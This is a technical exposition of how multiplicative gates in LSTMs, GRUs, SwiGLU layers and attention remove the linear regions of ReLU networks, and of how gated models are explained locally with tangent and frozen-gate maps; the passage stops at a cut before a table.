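# Why multiplicative gates break the piecewise linearity of neural networks, and how gated models are explained locally

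## Piecewise-linear networks and gated networks

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. It passes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the vector that represents a word, through a series of layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Without the nonlinear function, the layers would reduce to a single linear layer, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear. The choice of nonlinear function strongly affects how the network's predictions can be explained.

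Some neural networks get their nonlinearity from sharp bends and are exactly linear between them. These networks are piecewise linear, which means they have finitely many pieces, and on each piece the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. (Mathematicians call a function with a constant term affine, but "linear" includes it here.) Gated networks multiply a signal by a gate that scales it, and both the signal and the gate depend on the input. There are no linear pieces inside these products.

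### ReLU and the activation pattern

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias), and applies ReLU to the total. The unit is on if the total is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The activation pattern at a given network input is the list of units that are on.

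Seen this way, ReLU multiplies each total by 1 or by 0. A network with one hidden layer is therefore

f(x) = W₂ D(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ the biases, and D(x) a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write deep networks in the same form, with one such matrix per layer. All the nonlinearity sits in D(x). With m hidden units D(x) has at most 2^m possible values, and it does not change at all while x moves around without switching a unit on or off. Fix the pattern, and multiplying out gives

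f(x) = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂),

which is one matrix times x plus one constant vector.

For example, a network without biases might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units that compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its output is twice the first unit minus the second. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 cross at the origin and divide the plane into four wedges.

| Units on | Where | Output |
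|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 0 (right wedge) | x₁ + 3x₂ |
| first only | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 (top wedge) | 2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| second only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 0 (bottom wedge) | −x₁ + x₂ |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 (left wedge) | 0 |

At the input (3, 1) the hidden units output 4 and 2, so the network outputs 2·4 − 2 = 6, which matches the right wedge's formula, 3 + 3·1 = 6. Neighbouring formulas agree where they meet. For example, the first two rows both give 4x₁ on the line x₁ = x₂. But the coefficients change abruptly between wedges. Raising x₁ by a small amount increases the output in the right wedge and decreases it in the bottom one, so the effect of x₁ can be stated exactly within each wedge but not for the network as a whole.

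For one hidden layer, the number of regions follows from a classical result on how hyperplanes divide space. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives it, for m units and n inputs with the hyperplanes in general position, as the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to n. Two units and two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions. Eight units and two inputs give 37, far below the 2^8 = 256 conceivable activation patterns. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street illustrates this case as a patchwork of flat polygons. A second layer adds lines that bend where they cross the lines of the first. Within one polygon, the second layer receives a linear function of x, so its boundary there is straight. In the next polygon that function is different, so the boundary changes direction.

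Two different activation patterns can produce the same linear function, so a network can have more patterns than distinct linear pieces. Stargalla and his co-authors found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. One of their examples, a network with six hidden units and two inputs, has seven activation patterns, five of them on sets with an interior, but its function has only three pieces. For explaining predictions, the loosest usage is enough, in which a linear region is any set of inputs with an interior on which the network computes one fixed linear function. The inputs that share an activation pattern form such a set whenever they fill some volume.

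### OpenBox: a network as a set of linear classifiers

In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) used these facts to build an explanation method called OpenBox. Their central theorem is that the inputs sharing one activation pattern form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region (possibly unbounded) that contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

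The proof goes layer by layer. Every total in the first hidden layer is linear in x, so a unit is on exactly when x satisfies a linear inequality. Once the first layer's pattern of on and off units is fixed, the second layer's totals are also linear in x, and the states of its units add further linear inequalities. The same holds for each layer up to the last hidden one. Each inequality restricts x to one side of a hyperplane, so the inputs that share a pattern form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. The argument holds for any activation function with finitely many straight segments, of which ReLU is the simplest.

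The whole network is therefore equivalent to a finite list of polytopes, each paired with the linear classifier that applies inside it. Within each polytope, the classifier's scores are exactly linear, but its last step is usually softmax, a nonlinear function that turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. Because the scores are linear, the boundary between two classes is flat within the polytope, as in ordinary logistic regression.

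This is useful for interpretation because the coefficients are the ones the network uses, with no fitting error, and they hold for every input in the polytope. The coefficients of the inequalities also show which features of an input put it in this polytope rather than a neighboring one.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the network's responses. They tested both on small networks that classified images of two types of clothing, using a sample of 600 test images per task. LIME's fitted models did not match the network's predictions, with large errors on the harder task of distinguishing coats from pullovers, and sometimes returned "probabilities" outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox matched the network on every image, but algebra guarantees that, so its consistency is more informative. For about half of the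 images, OpenBox gave exactly the same coefficients to the image and its nearest neighbour. LIME's explanations of neighbouring images were less similar throughout. Setting OpenBox's most heavily weighted pixels to zero also changed the network's predictions more than doing the same with LIME's.

These networks were tiny, so their training data occupied few regions. One with 22 hidden units had 2^22 possible patterns, about four million, but its 20,000 training points fell into only 266 of them. The clothing networks had ten hidden units, and their training images occupied 78 and 23 of the 1,024 possible patterns. In a variant with sparse, non-negative weights, a single polytope held more than 98% of the coat and pullover images, which makes the network nearly a single linear classifier. An explanation that covers a whole region is most useful when the region is large, and we can't tell from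 these experiments how large the regions of a big network are.

Hanin and Rolnick's results give mixed evidence about how many linear regions networks have in practice. In two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks for recognising handwritten digits, they counted roughly half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 regions for three layers of 20 units. The count changed little during training and never grew exponentially. But the bound they prove grows as the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, and when a network has more inputs than units, the bound is just 2 to the number of units, which rules out nothing. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a given network's regions exactly is intractable (#P-hard) even with one hidden layer. They also prove that with two hidden layers it is NP-hard even to decide whether there is more than one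 region, under definitions of a region that depend only on the function the network computes.

So in practice one computes the linear function only at the input in question, which takes little computation, instead of listing the regions. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* that the network's value at x and its Jacobian there, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, completely determine this function. Within a region the Jacobian J is the coefficient matrix, W₂DW₁ in the one-layer case, and the constant is f(x) − Jx. Standard software computes both f(x) and J.

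To explain more than one prediction at a time, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed polytopes as the basic unit for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained network performs. Each polytope has a binary code, its activation pattern, and can be studied as a purely linear subnetwork. They chose polytopes partly because they describe a ReLU network's input-output map exactly and completely. They acknowledged that polytopes are far harder to reason about than single directions in the network's internal space, and that there are exponentially many of them. They hoped that neighbouring polytopes apply similar linear functions and so could be studied in groups.

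### Networks without bias terms

The formula becomes simpler still if every bias is zero. The constant term vanishes and leaves f(x) = W₂D(x)W₁x. Away from the region boundaries D does not change under a small movement of x, so the derivative of f at x is W₂D(x)W₁, which is the Jacobian J(x). Hence

f(x) = J(x)x

exactly, and the same holds at any depth, with a longer product of matrices. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, reach the identity by another route. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the output by k, because no unit changes state. Differentiate f(kx) = kf(x) with respect to k, set k = 1, and the identity appears.

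In the worked example, J = (1, 3) at the input (3, 1), and the output is 1·3 + 3·1 = 6. Each input contributes 3. Dividing the output into scores for the inputs in this way is called attribution, and here it is exact.

When a network has biases, the Jacobian times the input generally no longer equals the output. If the first hidden unit has a bias of −2, it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). At (3, 1) both units are still on and the Jacobian is still (1, 3), so Jx is still 6, but the output drops to 2·2 − 2 = 2. The difference of −4 is the bias, −2, times the derivative of the output with respect to it, 2. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, the output equals the Jacobian times the input, plus the sum of each bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. They also warn that the bias terms can be large in practical networks. The running averages stored by batch normalisation,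 a common method for rescaling activations during training, also act as biases, and in the networks they examined these were often much bigger than the explicit ones.

Their paper concludes from this that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no method that gives each input one score can both depend only on the local linear function and account for the whole output. A linear function of n inputs has n coefficients and a constant, but such a method gives only n scores. Networks without biases avoid the problem because their constant is zero.

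The identity has been used in image denoising. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) writes the cleaned image as A(y)y, where y is the noisy image and A(y) is the Jacobian at y. Each output pixel is then a weighted sum of noisy pixels, and one row of A(y) holds the weights. The rows average over smooth areas without blurring across edges, which is roughly what a person designing a denoiser by hand would aim for. The paper calls such a network "strictly linear", which is too strong because A(y) changes from one image to another. In the worked example (without biases), the input (3, 1) gives 6, so a linear function would give −6 for (−3, −1), but the network gives 0.

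### Gates in recurrent networks

Gates came into use to address a problem in training recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, its state, from each step to the next. Training sends error signals backwards through these steps, and in a plain recurrent network the signals tend to shrink towards zero or grow very large. When this happens, the network learns mostly from the latest items.

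The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, counters this with a memory cell whose content passes from step to step largely by addition. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) gives the form now in common use. Here x(t) is the input at step t, y(t−1) is the output of the previous step, each W and U is a weight matrix, each b is a bias vector, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. The function sigm(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1.

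| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| cell input | z(t) = tanh(Wz x(t) + Uz y(t−1) + bz) |
| input gate | i(t) = sigm(Wi x(t) + Ui y(t−1) + bi) |
| forget gate | f(t) = sigm(Wf x(t) + Uf y(t−1) + bf) |
| output gate | o(t) = sigm(Wo x(t) + Uo y(t−1) + bo) |
| cell state | c(t) = i(t) ⊙ z(t) + f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) |
| cell output | y(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t)) |

The network computes a candidate for storage, z(t), multiplies it by the input gate, and adds the result to the old memory multiplied by the forget gate. It then applies a squashing function to the updated memory, multiplies the result by the output gate, and outputs it.

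The input gate protects the stored content from irrelevant inputs. When i(t) is near 0, the current item leaves the memory untouched. The output gate protects the rest of the network from stored content that is not yet useful. The forget gate, added later, lets the cell clear stale content. It also governs how far back the network can learn. Arras and colleagues note that error signals travel back through the cell without loss only if this gate stays at or close to 1. At a constant 0.9, it would shrink a contribution to about 0.00003 of its size after a hundred steps.

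Gates have been described as a way to control the flow of information without being information themselves, a distinction that matters in later disputes about credit. An LSTM has three gated products at each step. Their signals are, in order, the candidate z(t), the old memory c(t−1), and the squashed new memory tanh(c(t)).

Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues proposed the gated recurrent unit (GRU) in 2014. It has two gates and no separate memory cell, so its state h(t) serves as both memory and output.

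| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| reset gate | r(t) = sigm(Wr x(t) + Ur h(t−1) + br) |
| update gate | u(t) = sigm(Wu x(t) + Uu h(t−1) + bu) |
| candidate state | k(t) = tanh(Wk x(t) + Uk (r(t) ⊙ h(t−1)) + bk) |
| new state | h(t) = (1 − u(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) + u(t) ⊙ k(t) |

The reset gate lets the network drop old content when it forms a new candidate. With r(t) near 0 the candidate depends on the current input alone, as though the sequence had just begun. The update gate sets the mixture of old state and candidate, and so does the work of the LSTM's input and forget gates together: whatever share of the old state it keeps, it withholds from the new. (Some papers exchange the roles of u and 1 − u, which changes nothing of substance.)

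A gate acts much like the matrix D(x) in a ReLU network, since i(t) ⊙ z(t) is z(t) multiplied by a diagonal matrix with the gate's values on the diagonal. But the entries of D(x) are always 0 or 1 and are constant within a region, whereas a sigmoid gate can take any value between 0 and 1 and generally changes whenever its input does.

### SwiGLU

Most current language models are not recurrent. They are transformers, which alternate attention layers, where information passes between the words of a text, with feed-forward layers that process each position separately. The older kind of feed-forward layer could be the one-hidden-layer ReLU network described above. Its gated successor SwiGLU has no biases in its usual form and computes

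SwiGLU(x) = V (Swish(Wx) ⊙ Zx), with Swish(g) = g · sigm(g),

where W, Z and V are weight matrices and x is the vector for one position. Wx feeds the gate, Zx is the signal, and V mixes the products into the layer's output. Noam Shazeer introduced this layer in 2020, and Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, call it a common design in language models that generate text word by word, with adoption in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families.

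Unlike an LSTM's gates, which stay between 0 and 1, this gate can take values outside that range. Swish(4) is about 3.93, and Swish(x) gets closer to x as x increases further, so the gate can amplify the signal as well as damp it. For negative inputs, Swish is slightly below zero (Swish(−4) is about −0.07), so the gate can also reverse the signal's sign.

Ge and colleagues found that in a SwiGLU model with 30 million parameters, only about 5% of the gate's inputs exceeded 0.88, but these accounted for about 55% of the summed squares of the products. Cutting them off after training raised the model's loss sharply. A model trained from the start with a gate that falls back to zero for large inputs came within about 0.1% of the original's loss. Language modelling therefore doesn't seem to require the unbounded range, at least at that size, although SwiGLU models come to rely on it during training.

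## Why a product of two varying signals has no linear regions

A function is linear on a region exactly when its slopes are constant there, that is, when all its second derivatives are zero. For a function of several inputs, these derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in input i changes as input j changes. A gated product has linear regions only if its Hessian is zero throughout some open set of inputs.

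### The second-derivative test

Suppose that the gate and the signal are both linear functions of the input x, with coefficient vectors (gradients) a and b:

p(x) = (a·x + α)(b·x + β).

Differentiating twice removes the constants α and β and leaves

H = ab′ + ba′,

where ab′ is the matrix with entry aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. H is the same at every x, so unless it is zero, p is not linear anywhere.

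The second derivative of p along a straight line in direction v is v′Hv = 2(a·v)(b·v). If neither a nor b is zero, the directions with a·v = 0 form a hyperplane, and so do the directions with b·v = 0. Two hyperplanes cannot cover the whole space, so some direction v makes both factors nonzero, and p is a parabola along it. H is therefore zero only if a or b is zero, meaning the gate or the signal is constant.

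The simplest case is p = x₁x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 adds x₂ to the product, so the coefficient of x₁ is x₂ and changes whenever x₂ does. No fixed pair of coefficients gives the exact product across even a small region of inputs.

ReLU passes this test because the 0 or 1 that multiplies each total is constant on either side of zero, but a sigmoid gate fails it. If s is the gate's total and t is the signal, the product is sigm(s)·t. Its mixed second derivative, taken once in s and once in t, is sigm′(s) = sigm(s)(1 − sigm(s)), which is positive for every s. This derivative falls from 0.25 at s = 0 to about 0.00005 at s = 10, so the product is nearly linear, but never exactly linear, when the gate is almost fully open or shut. For SwiGLU the mixed derivative is Swish′(s), which is zero only at s ≈ −1.28. The inputs that give this value form a hyperplane, which has no interior.

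This argument has two gaps. First, if the factors are curved, their curvature can cancel. For example, √x times √x is x, although neither factor is constant. Second, the nonlinear parts of two gated units can cancel when the units are added. Since sigm(s) + sigm(−s) = 1, two units with opposite gates and the same linear signal t add up to t.

A standard theorem closes both gaps for networks built only from smooth functions such as sigmoid, tanh and Swish. These functions are analytic, meaning a power series represents them around every point, and sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic. If the second derivatives of an analytic function are zero throughout any open region, they are zero everywhere. So an LSTM or a stack of SwiGLU layers either is linear over its entire input space or has no linear region.

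### Smooth activations and products are separate causes

The same theorem applies to a plain network with tanh units and no gates. An LSTM has both smooth activation functions and multiplications, and either could rule out linear regions, so their effects are easy to confuse. Replacing the smooth activation functions with piecewise linear ones isolates the effect of the multiplications.

The hard sigmoid is a/4 + 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1, and the matching replacement for tanh(a) is a, cut off at −1 and 1. Using these functions in place of the sigmoid and tanh is enough to make a plain feed-forward or recurrent network piecewise linear, by the layer-by-layer argument that Chu and colleagues used for OpenBox.

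In an LSTM it is not enough. For example, suppose an LSTM has one unit, one input number x, input weights all equal to 1, no biases and an initially empty memory. At the first step the forget gate has no effect because the memory is empty. The new memory stays between −1 and 1, where its squashing function leaves it unchanged. The output is therefore the input gate times the candidate times the output gate.

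| x | Input and output gates | Candidate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −2 to −1 | (x + 2)/4 | −1 | −(x + 2)²/16 |
| −1 to 1 | (x + 2)/4 | x | x(x + 2)²/16 |
| 1 to 2 | (x + 2)/4 | 1 | (x + 2)²/16 |
| above 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first and last pieces are linear, and there the gates are stuck at 0 or 1. The middle piece is cubic.

Later steps raise the degree quickly. Suppose the previous output y(t−1) is, within one piece, a polynomial of degree d in all the inputs so far. The gates and the candidate at step t are linear in x(t) and y(t−1), so they have degree at most d. The input gate times the candidate has degree 2d. The forget gate times the old memory has a lower degree, because the old memory's degree is below d. The new memory therefore has degree 2d, and multiplying it by the output gate gives an output of degree 3d. The gates have degree 1 at the first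 step, so the degrees are as follows.

| Step | Gates and candidate | Memory c(t) | Output y(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| t | 3^(t−1) | 2·3^(t−1) | 3^t |

For a GRU, the same counting gives 2, 6, 18, and in general 2·3^(t−1) at step t, because the reset gate multiplies the old state before the candidate is computed, and the update gate then multiplies the candidate.

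These degrees are upper limits. With the earlier steps held fixed, the LSTM's output is at most cubic in the current item. The high powers come from early items, which pass through new gates at every later step. A high degree does not necessarily mean strong curvature, because the coefficients can be small. A gate stuck at 0 or 1 is constant and adds nothing to the degree. Where all the gates are stuck, this LSTM is piecewise linear, which is why some designers of recurrent networks use step functions as gates.

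The boundaries between pieces curve as well. In the single-unit example, let the recurrent weights also be 1. At the second step the gates shut completely when x(2) + y(1) falls to −2. For x(1) between −1 and 1, this happens along the curve

x(2) = −2 − x(1)(x(1) + 2)²/16.

The piece on the open side of this curve is not convex, because a straight segment between two of its points near the curve can leave the piece and re-enter it. OpenBox's regions are polytopes because every boundary is flat, so its central theorem does not apply here.

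Feed-forward layers behave the same way. If ReLU replaces Swish in a SwiGLU layer, each piece is quadratic. Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Hadamard product in deep learning*, a survey of the element-wise product, that stacking polynomial layers multiplies their degrees, so N quadratic layers reach degree 2^N. Ten such layers could reach degree 1,024.

### Gated products as tensor contractions

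Gates are one case of a more general operation. It combines two vectors, x and h, through an array of weights with three indices:

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Tₖᵢⱼ xᵢ hⱼ.

There is one weight for each output k and each pair of entries, one from x and one from h. Summing an array of weights against vectors in this way is a tensor contraction. For a single output, the weights might give

y = x₁h₁ + 2x₁h₂ + 3x₂h₂.

If h is fixed at (1, 1), this is 3x₁ + 3x₂. If h is fixed at (2, 0), it is 2x₁. In general, fixing h lets one sum over j first, which gives a matrix M(h) with entries Σⱼ Tₖᵢⱼhⱼ, so y = M(h)x is linear in x. Likewise, fixing x makes y linear in h. But if h is computed from x, the matrix changes as x changes. With h = x, the example becomes x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂².

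An element-wise product of Wx and Uh is the special case Tₖᵢⱼ = WₖᵢUₖⱼ, which needs far fewer weights. If x, h and y each have 1,000 entries, a full array has a billion weights, while W and U together have two million. Chrysos and colleagues also derive element-wise products by starting from a general polynomial in the inputs, whose number of weights grows exponentially with its degree, and restricting the arrays to a simpler (low-rank) form.

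*Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* (Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) uses products of this kind to describe gating, attention and hypernetworks (networks that compute the weights of another network). It shows that layers with such products strictly enlarge the set of functions a network can represent. The second-derivative test explains why for ReLU networks. Every piece of a ReLU network is linear, so the network cannot compute x₁x₂ exactly on any region.

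### Attention and division by a norm

Transformers contain products even when their feed-forward layers have no gates. At each position, an attention layer computes a score for every position it can read from. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of vectors called values. Each value is a linear function of the vector at its position. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so the layer multiplies two varying quantities.

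With only two positions, the attention weights are sigmoid gates. If s is the difference between the two scores and v₁ and v₂ are the values, the output is

sigm(s)v₁ + (1 − sigm(s))v₂ = v₂ + sigm(s)(v₁ − v₂).

This is a sigmoid gate applied to the signal v₁ − v₂, and it fails the test for the same reason as the gates of an LSTM. Removing softmax would not make the output piecewise linear. Each score is the dot product of the query and the key, both linear in the input, and multiplying the score by a value gives a cubic polynomial. If the attention weights are held fixed, the output is linear in the values.

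Transformers also usually rescale vectors between layers by dividing each one by a measure of its size. (Layer normalisation first subtracts the mean, a linear step.) Dividing a vector x by its length ‖x‖ multiplies every entry by the same gate, 1/‖x‖. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). A linear function would send their midpoint, (3.5, 3.5), to the midpoint of the results, (0.7, 0.7), but division by length sends it to about (0.707, 0.707).

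The function x/‖x‖ is not linear on any region, however small. Suppose it were equal to Ax + c on some region, for a fixed matrix A and vector c. Lengthening x slightly does not change x/‖x‖, so Ax would have to be zero for every x in the region, which is only possible if A is the zero matrix. The output would then be constant, but it can't be, because the direction of x varies over the region. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which changes the function very slightly but does not make it linear. Batch normalisation, by contrast, divides by stored constants when the network makes a prediction, so it stays linear.

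A transformer with ReLU feed-forward layers is therefore not piecewise linear. Black and colleagues set out their polytope description for a network without attention.

### Approximating a product with linear pieces

One might object that exact linearity matters little, because piecewise-linear functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set, including products, as closely as one likes.

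We can approximate xy with linear pieces on the square where x and y are both between −1 and 1. We cut the square into small squares of side h, then cut each of those into two triangles along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. On each triangle, we use the linear function that equals xy at the three corners. The largest error is h²/4, in the middle of the diagonal. With h = 0.2, the largest error is 0.01 and there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 triangles. Reducing it to 0.0001 requires h = 0.02, which gives 20,000 triangles.

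A deep ReLU network can produce many such pieces from few units, as Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed. His construction starts with squaring and uses a "tooth" function g, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Three ReLU units compute it:

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2 ReLU(x − 1).

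Applying g to its own output gives two teeth, applying it again gives four, and each further layer doubles the number. Write g₁ for g and gₛ for the result of applying it s times. The function x − g₁(x)/4 equals x² at 0, 1/2 and 1. Subtracting g₂(x)/16 makes it match at the quarters too. After m rounds,

fₘ(x) = x − Σₛ gₛ(x)/4^s, with s running from 1 to m,

equals x² at 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points, and its error is at most 1/4^(m+1). Nine rounds give 512 pieces and an error just under one in a million. The identity

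xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²)

then turns squares into products. The depth, the number of units and the number of weights all grow only in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) credits Yarotsky with the link between sawtooth functions and squaring, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives explicit constants: a network at most five units wide and ½log₂(1/ε), rounded up, plus one layers deep. For squaring with an error of one in a million, that is 11 layers.

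This efficiency depends on depth. Yarotsky also proved that at a fixed depth, the number of units needed to approximate any smooth nonlinear function to within ε grows at least as a power of 1/ε. With one hidden layer, it grows at least in proportion to 1/√ε, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes about ten times as many units. According to *Exploring the Approximation Capabilities of Multiplicative Neural Networks for Smooth Functions*, networks with multiplication can approximate some classes of smooth functions with significantly fewer layers and neurons than ReLU networks need.

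These results concern how large a network must be to approximate a product. The size of the linear pieces matters more for local explanations, and a deep network cannot make them larger. Along the line x = y the product is x², and no straight line stays within ε of x² over an interval longer than √(8ε). This limit applies however the approximation is built. It is about 0.28 for an error of 0.01 and about 0.003 for an error of 0.000001.

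The coefficients on each piece also depend on where the approximation puts its boundaries. On the grid with h = 0.2, the point (0.45, 0.45) falls in a triangle where the approximation has coefficients of 0.4 for both x and y. Shifting the grid by 0.1 in both directions changes the coefficients at that point to 0.5. The true slopes there are 0.45. Both approximations are within 0.01 of the product, but they give different explanations of it, and the product gives no reason to choose one grid over the other.

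Perrett, Wood and Brown (2023), in *A max-affine spline approximation of neural networks using the Legendre transform*, approximate whole trained networks with linear pieces. They add a multiple of the squared length of the input to the network's function, large enough to make it convex (curving upwards in every direction). Subtracting the same term from the original function gives a concave one, which curves downwards. They approximate each of these two functions with planes that touch it, then average the two approximations, which cancels the added term. For xy, adding and subtracting ½(x² + y²) gives ½(x + y)² and −½(x − y)², whose average is xy.

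With one plane for each of the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the approximations of nine sigmoid networks lost 0.36 to 1.23 percentage points of test accuracy, and the convolutional network lost the most. The approximations of ReLU networks lost 0.86 to 1.01 points even though those networks were already piecewise linear, so some of the loss comes from the method itself. The comparison included no gated networks. It also measured classification accuracy, which is a weaker test than checking whether the approximation's coefficients match the network's slopes.

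### Spline theory and soft codes

Some accounts of neural networks as splines (functions made of simple pieces) appear to include gated networks. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) build their theory on the max-affine spline, which at each input takes the largest of several linear functions. ReLU has this form because it returns the larger of 0 and its input, and so does max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of numbers. They prove that a network made of linear layers and convex piecewise-linear operations is a composition of max-affine splines, so it has one matrix and one constant vector per region, as a ReLU network does.

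An appendix extends this to plain recurrent networks. When the network is unrolled over time, its output is a sum with one term for each past input, and each term contains a chain of weight matrices and on-off matrices. For LSTMs and GRUs, the paper gives a weaker result, a corollary stating that compositions of max-affine splines can approximate a network with other operations, such as the sigmoids in these models, arbitrarily closely. This is correct as a statement about approximation, but replacing the sigmoids with splines leaves the products in place, and the result is the piecewise polynomial of degree up to 3^t.

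A single max-affine spline cannot closely approximate a product, because the maximum of several linear functions is always convex, whereas xy curves upwards along the line x = y and downwards along x = −y. Approximating it takes a composition of splines, as in Yarotsky's construction, and the same limit on the size of the pieces applies. *Mad Max* also cautions in its proofs that for a smooth network, such as a sigmoid network, the derivative gives the network's linear function only at the point where it is computed, not throughout a region.

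In *From Hard to Soft* (2018), Balestriero and Baraniuk extend their theory to smooth activations. In the original version, each unit has a code with a single 1 and otherwise 0s, which records which of its linear functions is the largest. They replace the 0s and 1s with probabilities because a hard code does not show how close an input is to a boundary. A ReLU unit with a total of 0.01 has the same hard code as one with a total of 10, but the soft codes are about 0.5025 and 0.99995.

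For ReLU the two linear functions are z and 0, and softmax gives them the weights sigm(z) and 1 − sigm(z). The weighted average is

sigm(z)·z + (1 − sigm(z))·0 = z·sigm(z),

which is Swish. A parameter β makes the choice harder or softer by replacing sigm(z) with sigm(ηz), where η = β/(1 − β). As β approaches 1 the function approaches ReLU, at β = ½ it is the Swish above, and at β = 0 both weights are ½ and the output is z/2. So softening ReLU turns it into a gated product in which z is both the signal and the gate's total. This accounts for the Swish inside SwiGLU, but not for its multiplication by the second signal, Zx. The paper deals with activation functions and pooling, not with the gates of recurrent networks.

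Black and colleagues cite this paper when they suggest that "soft" polytopes might extend their approach to Swish and to GELU, another smooth relative of ReLU. When a reader doubted that polytopes could handle smooth functions, they replied that the binary codes would become vectors of values between 0 and 1. Every input would still have a code, but the inputs would no longer be grouped into linear regions.

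A ReLU network has finitely many binary codes for infinitely many inputs, so some codes must cover whole volumes of input space. A soft code, by contrast, changes whenever the unit's total changes. If the total is x₁ + x₂, the inputs with soft code sigm(1) ≈ 0.73 form the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which has no area. If a second unit has the total x₁ − x₂, each pair of soft codes belongs to exactly one input. The codes at an input still give a matrix and a constant that reproduce the output there, but this matrix and constant are generally valid only at that input.

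Nearby inputs have similar soft codes, so Black and colleagues' proposal to study neighbouring polytopes in groups could still work in some form. Researchers would have to choose how much the codes may differ within a group, because the network no longer has boundaries that determine this.

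## Two substitutes for a linear region: the tangent and the frozen gate

A gated network has no linear regions, but researchers still explain its individual predictions with two kinds of linear model, the tangent map and the frozen-gate map. People call both "local linear models" and use the same name for the exact linear function that a ReLU network computes on a region, although the three have different properties.

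### Three meanings of "local linear model"

Let x₀ be the input to explain, and x any other input.

| Model | Formula | What it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Function exact on a region | f(x) = Ax + c for every x in a region around x₀ | the output and its slopes, throughout the region |
| Tangent map | f(x₀) + J(x₀)(x − x₀) | the output and its slopes, at x₀ |
| Frozen-gate map | A(x₀)x, where f(x) = A(x)x | the output, at x₀ |

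The tangent map is the flat surface that touches the network's function at x₀, and its slope is the Jacobian J(x₀). It exists wherever the function is smooth. Its error comes from curvature and grows roughly with the square of the distance from x₀, so halving a small distance usually divides the error by about four.

To construct the frozen-gate map, we first write the network as a matrix times the input, f(x) = A(x)x, where the matrix depends on the input through the gates. We then run the network on x₀, record the value of every gate, and hold those values constant. This gives a fixed matrix, A(x₀), that we can multiply by any input.

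In a ReLU network without biases, the three models are identical. A(x) is the Jacobian and is constant within a region, and f(x₀) = J(x₀)x₀, so all three reduce to J(x₀)x. With biases, the models are still identical as long as the frozen-gate map keeps the constant term.

Gates that vary smoothly separate them. For a product of a gate g(x) and a signal s(x), the slopes are

(slopes of the product) = g · (slopes of s) + s · (slopes of g).

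The tangent map contains both terms, but the frozen-gate map contains only the first. In a ReLU network the second term is zero because the gate is constant on either side of the threshold. In an LSTM or a SwiGLU layer it is generally nonzero, so the frozen-gate map has the wrong slopes even at x₀.

### A sigmoid gate at one input

A simple example is f = sigm(a)·b at a = 0 and b = 2, where the gate is 0.5 and the output is 1. The slope in a is sigm′(0)·b = 0.25 · 2 = 0.5, and the slope in b is the gate's value, 0.5. The tangent map is therefore 1 + 0.5a + 0.5(b − 2) = 0.5a + 0.5b, and the frozen-gate map is 0.5b. With b held at 2, the two maps give the following values as a varies.

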